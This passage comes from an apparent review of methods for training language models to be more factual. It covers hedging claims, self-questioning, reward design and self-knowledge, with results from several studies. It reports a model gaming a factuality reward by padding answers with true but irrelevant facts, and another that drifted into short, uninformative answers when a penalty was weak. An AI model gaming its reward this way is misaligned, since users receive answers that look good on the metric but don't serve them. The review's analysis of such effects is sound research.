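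On biographies, the two stages raised precision, not counting hedged claims, from 38.8% to 65.4% for Mistral and from 51.9% to 71.4% for Llama. Mistral's false claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5 per biography, but its true claims also fell, from 17.7 to 12.3. It added 6.3 hedged claims per biography, so readers can see what is missing. Human raters found answers most helpful when training aimed to hedge about 20% of claims, and less helpful at 60%.

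Yang and colleagues tested whether the hedges were in the right place by turning each hedged claim into a short question for the same model. Mistral got 81% of the questions wrong on biographies, so most of its hedges there were justified. On LongFact, a question set whose topics the models know much more about, it got only 55% wrong, so nearly half of its hedges were on facts it could state when asked.

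### Training a model to question itself

Training can also teach a model to check its own answer before giving it. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) did this with trivia questions. The model drafts an answer, writes and answers a related checking question, then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise, it declines.

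The researchers built the training examples from the model's own answers. A larger model wrote the checking questions and judged whether the answers agreed. False statements stayed in the examples, but the better versions of the method did not reward the model for learning to write them, so that it would not practise its own mistakes.

For Gemma 2 9B, one of these versions cut wrong answers on TriviaQA from 22.0% to 10.0% of questions, while right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.7%. Training the model to decline questions it had got wrong reduced wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but right answers fell to 64.3%. Resampling, which compares several fresh answers and requires no training, did nearly as well as the new method, with 74.0% right and 11.3% wrong. For this model, the new method's main advantage over resampling is that it needs only a single pass. Resampling worked much worse for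 some smaller models.

The researchers kept only examples in which agreement went with a right answer and disagreement with a wrong one, so the model was never trained on errors that it makes consistently. The training questions were also all short, with one correct answer each, so the method's effect on biographies is unknown.

### What different rewards encourage

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The choice of score matters a great deal. Suppose a model could include ten claims in a biography, with a 99% chance of being right about the first, 90% about each of the next four and 30% about each of the last five. The table assumes the errors are independent.

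| Claims written | Expected true claims | Expected false claims | Expected precision | True minus false | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.98 | 99% |
| 5 | 4.59 | 0.41 | 92% | 4.18 | 65% |
| 10 | 6.09 | 3.91 | 61% | 2.18 | 0.2% |

If the reward is the number of true claims, the model should write all ten, because a guess can only help (u₂ is zero in the threshold formula). A reward for precision favours one safe claim. Subtracting a point for each error favours five claims, which is probably what a reader would want. A reward for having no errors favours an empty answer.

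### Factuality rewards in practice

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a less obvious way that a model gamed a reward. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details were hard to find, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but mostly irrelevant to the question.

The researchers therefore combined three terms. With F supported claims out of T,

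reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

where R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 7,000 synthetic questions, some of them in a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | True claims | False claims | How often a judge prefers the new answer |
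|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The model rewarded for precision and detail had excellent results in every column but the last. It padded its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant. The version rewarded for precision and relevance, which the researchers chose as their main model, cut false claims by half while stating more true ones.

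The researchers warn that a model trained only for factuality learns to write much shorter, less detailed answers, as the example of ten claims would suggest. In the table, the effect is small. With precision as the only reward, the average number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, and the number of true claims rose. The "+ 1" in the formula may have limited the fall. The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that one true claim scores only 0.50, while ten score 0.91. In the example, the formula would favour five claims over one or ten. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, and combines a checklist of facts with a penalty for answers that are too long.

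Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use the all-or-nothing reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also earns 1, so this reward should favour declining to answer. A second term counters this by penalising the model being trained for moving too far from its original behaviour. When this penalty was too weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers.

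Training Qwen3-8B with a suitable penalty, on questions from real conversations with chatbots, shortened its biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6 but hardly changed the number of correct claims, which went from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions from PopQA, the model declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%.

*Only Say What You Know* found almost no benefit from training the same model with the same kind of reward. Precision on biographies was 30.7% before training and 29.6% after, while Chen and colleagues report an increase from 23.8% to 54.2%. The two training runs must have differed in some important way. The earlier table is therefore better evidence that Calibration-Aware Generation outperforms an untrained model than that it outperforms reward training.

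Here are the gains and costs of the main methods, calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Training signal | Tested on | Errors removed | True content lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration-Aware Generation | Web evidence for each reasoning sentence | Qwen3-8B, biographies | About 47% | About 7% |
| LoGU | FActScore label for each claim | Mistral 7B, biographies | 77% | 31% |
| Self-questioning | Correct answers and agreement between answers | Gemma 2 9B, trivia | 55% | 3% |
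| Precision and relevance reward | Web evidence and a judge's preference | Llama 3.1 8B, six sets | 51% | None (23% gained) |
| All-or-nothing reward | Contradiction with web pages | Qwen3-8B, biographies | 76% | 2% |

The figures for Calibration-Aware Generation are estimates from precision and recall, and the limit on recall may hide some of the loss. In every row, new true claims can also offset old ones that disappeared.

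### Do the models learn what they know?

A label from web evidence records whether someone could confirm a claim, not whether the model knew it. A model could learn to predict these labels from its own uncertainty or from general rules, such as that exact dates for obscure people are often wrong. After LoGU training, 39% of Llama's hedges in biographies were about dates, which fits either explanation. When Yax and colleagues trained models to predict their own accuracy, the models learned some of both.

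Web labels can also train a model to leave out true facts that are hard to find online. If the labels in these training sets are as noisy as Amatya and colleagues found VeriScore's to be, about a third of the claims marked "unsupported" were true. A test that uses the same kind of label would count leaving them out as an improvement. The all-or-nothing reward has the opposite problem, because it doesn't penalize false claims that no web page contradicts.

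Some evidence points to self-knowledge. When Chen and colleagues told their trained model to answer every PopQA question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. The model still had the facts, and training had made it more selective about when to answer.

Training on another model's examples is a better test, because general rules about risky topics should transfer between models, but one model's uncertainty should not. Gemma 2 9B learned to decline about 15% of trivia questions from examples based on its own answers, but only 1.5% from Qwen2.5 7B's examples. With examples from a larger model in the same family, Gemma 2 2B declined 4% of questions instead of about 25%. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that different families of models represent uncertainty differently. A simpler explanation for the Gemma 2 2B result is that a larger model knows more, so its examples contain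 fewer refusals.

The result from LoGU is harder to interpret. Llama's precision on biographies was 51.9% with no training. After the first stage of training, it rose to 58.5% with Llama's own examples but fell to 46.8% with examples from Mistral. Mistral's examples may have marked the wrong claims as doubtful for Llama. They may also have contained true facts that Llama didn't know, the problem Gekhman and colleagues found. After the second stage, the difference between the two sets of examples was only about two points.

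Asking a trained model about its own claims would test self-knowledge more directly. Suppose training worked perfectly on the opening section's 100 claims, so that the model left out the 40 it would have rejected and changed nothing else. It would endorse all 60 remaining claims, including 12 false ones, so asking it to check its answer again would find none of the remaining errors. Its Self-Known score would rise from 80% to 100%, and its Self-Unknown score would fall from 70% to 0%.
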